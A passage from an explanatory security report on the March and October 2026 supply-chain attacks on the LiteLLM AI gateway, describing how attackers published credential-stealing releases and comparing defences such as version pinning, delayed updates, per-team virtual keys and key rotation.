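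The attackers also tried to delay the response. Proulx (2026) found that they used a maintainer's account to suppress the public warning and expose 70 of the company's private code repositories.

The number of victims is uncertain. The download count is higher than the number of affected machines because automated build systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) presents the exposure as fact in its headline, but its summary describes credentials that "may" have leaked.

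According to a post on techfordev, the first confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, with four terabytes of data affected. The post also reports 33,185 stolen secrets, of which 3,760 still worked on 6 April. But it dates the malicious releases to mid-March instead of 24 March, so its other details need confirmation.

### October: a key nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's own account of the second compromise. On 27 May, someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

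On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave control of all the organisation's repositories. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and make LiteLLM's release system fetch a malicious copy of the code.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week so it could publish more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

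LiteLLM's official system therefore built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0, which appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* ("LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a credential stealer") that the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images. In March, users of the official Docker image had been safe because LiteLLM had specified exact versions of the packages in it.

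Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that both parts of the malware ran every time Python started. Cornelißen adds that the malware stole browser passwords and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach, as someone would if they planned to use or resell the access. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The October attacker has not been identified. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

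### Hiding the gateway or pinning the package

A private network would have blocked strangers' requests to the gateway that Microsoft studied, but not the malicious packages, because the owners' own systems downloaded them.

Pinning LiteLLM to an exact, older version would have kept out all three malicious releases. The pin has to apply even when LiteLLM is installed as a dependency of another package. According to CryptoSlate's timeline, 2,337 packages depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the March versions.

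But a pinned package, like a pinned model, misses later fixes. In March, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. Both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack, contained the MCP test flaw. An owner who stayed pinned to either version would have avoided October's malware but remained open to the kind of break-in Microsoft described.

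| Defence | Attack on a reachable gateway | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Private network | Keeps strangers' requests out | No effect |
| Pinned version | No effect, and may preserve a flaw | Keeps new releases out |
| Immediate updates | Close published flaws | May install the malware sooner |
| Signature checks | No effect | Can catch a package uploaded outside the release system, but not October's signed version |
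| Limits on outgoing connections | Hinder mining and callbacks, but not keys returned in a reply | Block stolen data from leaving for an unapproved address |

### Protecting the keys

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, instead of sharing the master key. Suppose 50 employees each have a virtual key with a limit of $20 a day. A thief could spend at most $20 a day with one key, or $1,000 a day with all of them. These limits don't apply to a thief who has the provider's key, so the owner still needs to set spending limits with the provider.

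Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a secrets store instead of in environment variables, where the intruder it described looked first. An intruder could still get the keys, because the gateway must be able to fetch them, and the harvester that InferD caught tries to fetch them using the machine's identity. The owner should allow that identity to read only the keys the gateway needs, and the database should accept connections only from the gateway's private network.

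Waiting a day before installing any new release is a simple precaution. It would have kept out all three malicious versions, which were gone from PyPI within six hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and the owner can first try those on an isolated machine that holds no real keys. Docker users should select an image by its digest, because a label such as "latest" can point to a different image the next day.

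After a breach, as with a hijacked Ray cluster, the owner has to rebuild the machine and then replace every key it could reach, including the master key and all the virtual keys. The rebuild has to come first because an intruder who still controls the software could steal the new keys too. Microsoft found that an intruder had altered RAGFlow, a program companies use to build RAG systems, to copy each provider key as someone entered it.

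Replacing only the keys known to be stolen can leave other exposed keys in use, and even a known one can be overlooked. LiteLLM's staff identified the exposed master key in May but did not replace it. After the October attack, the company began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached.
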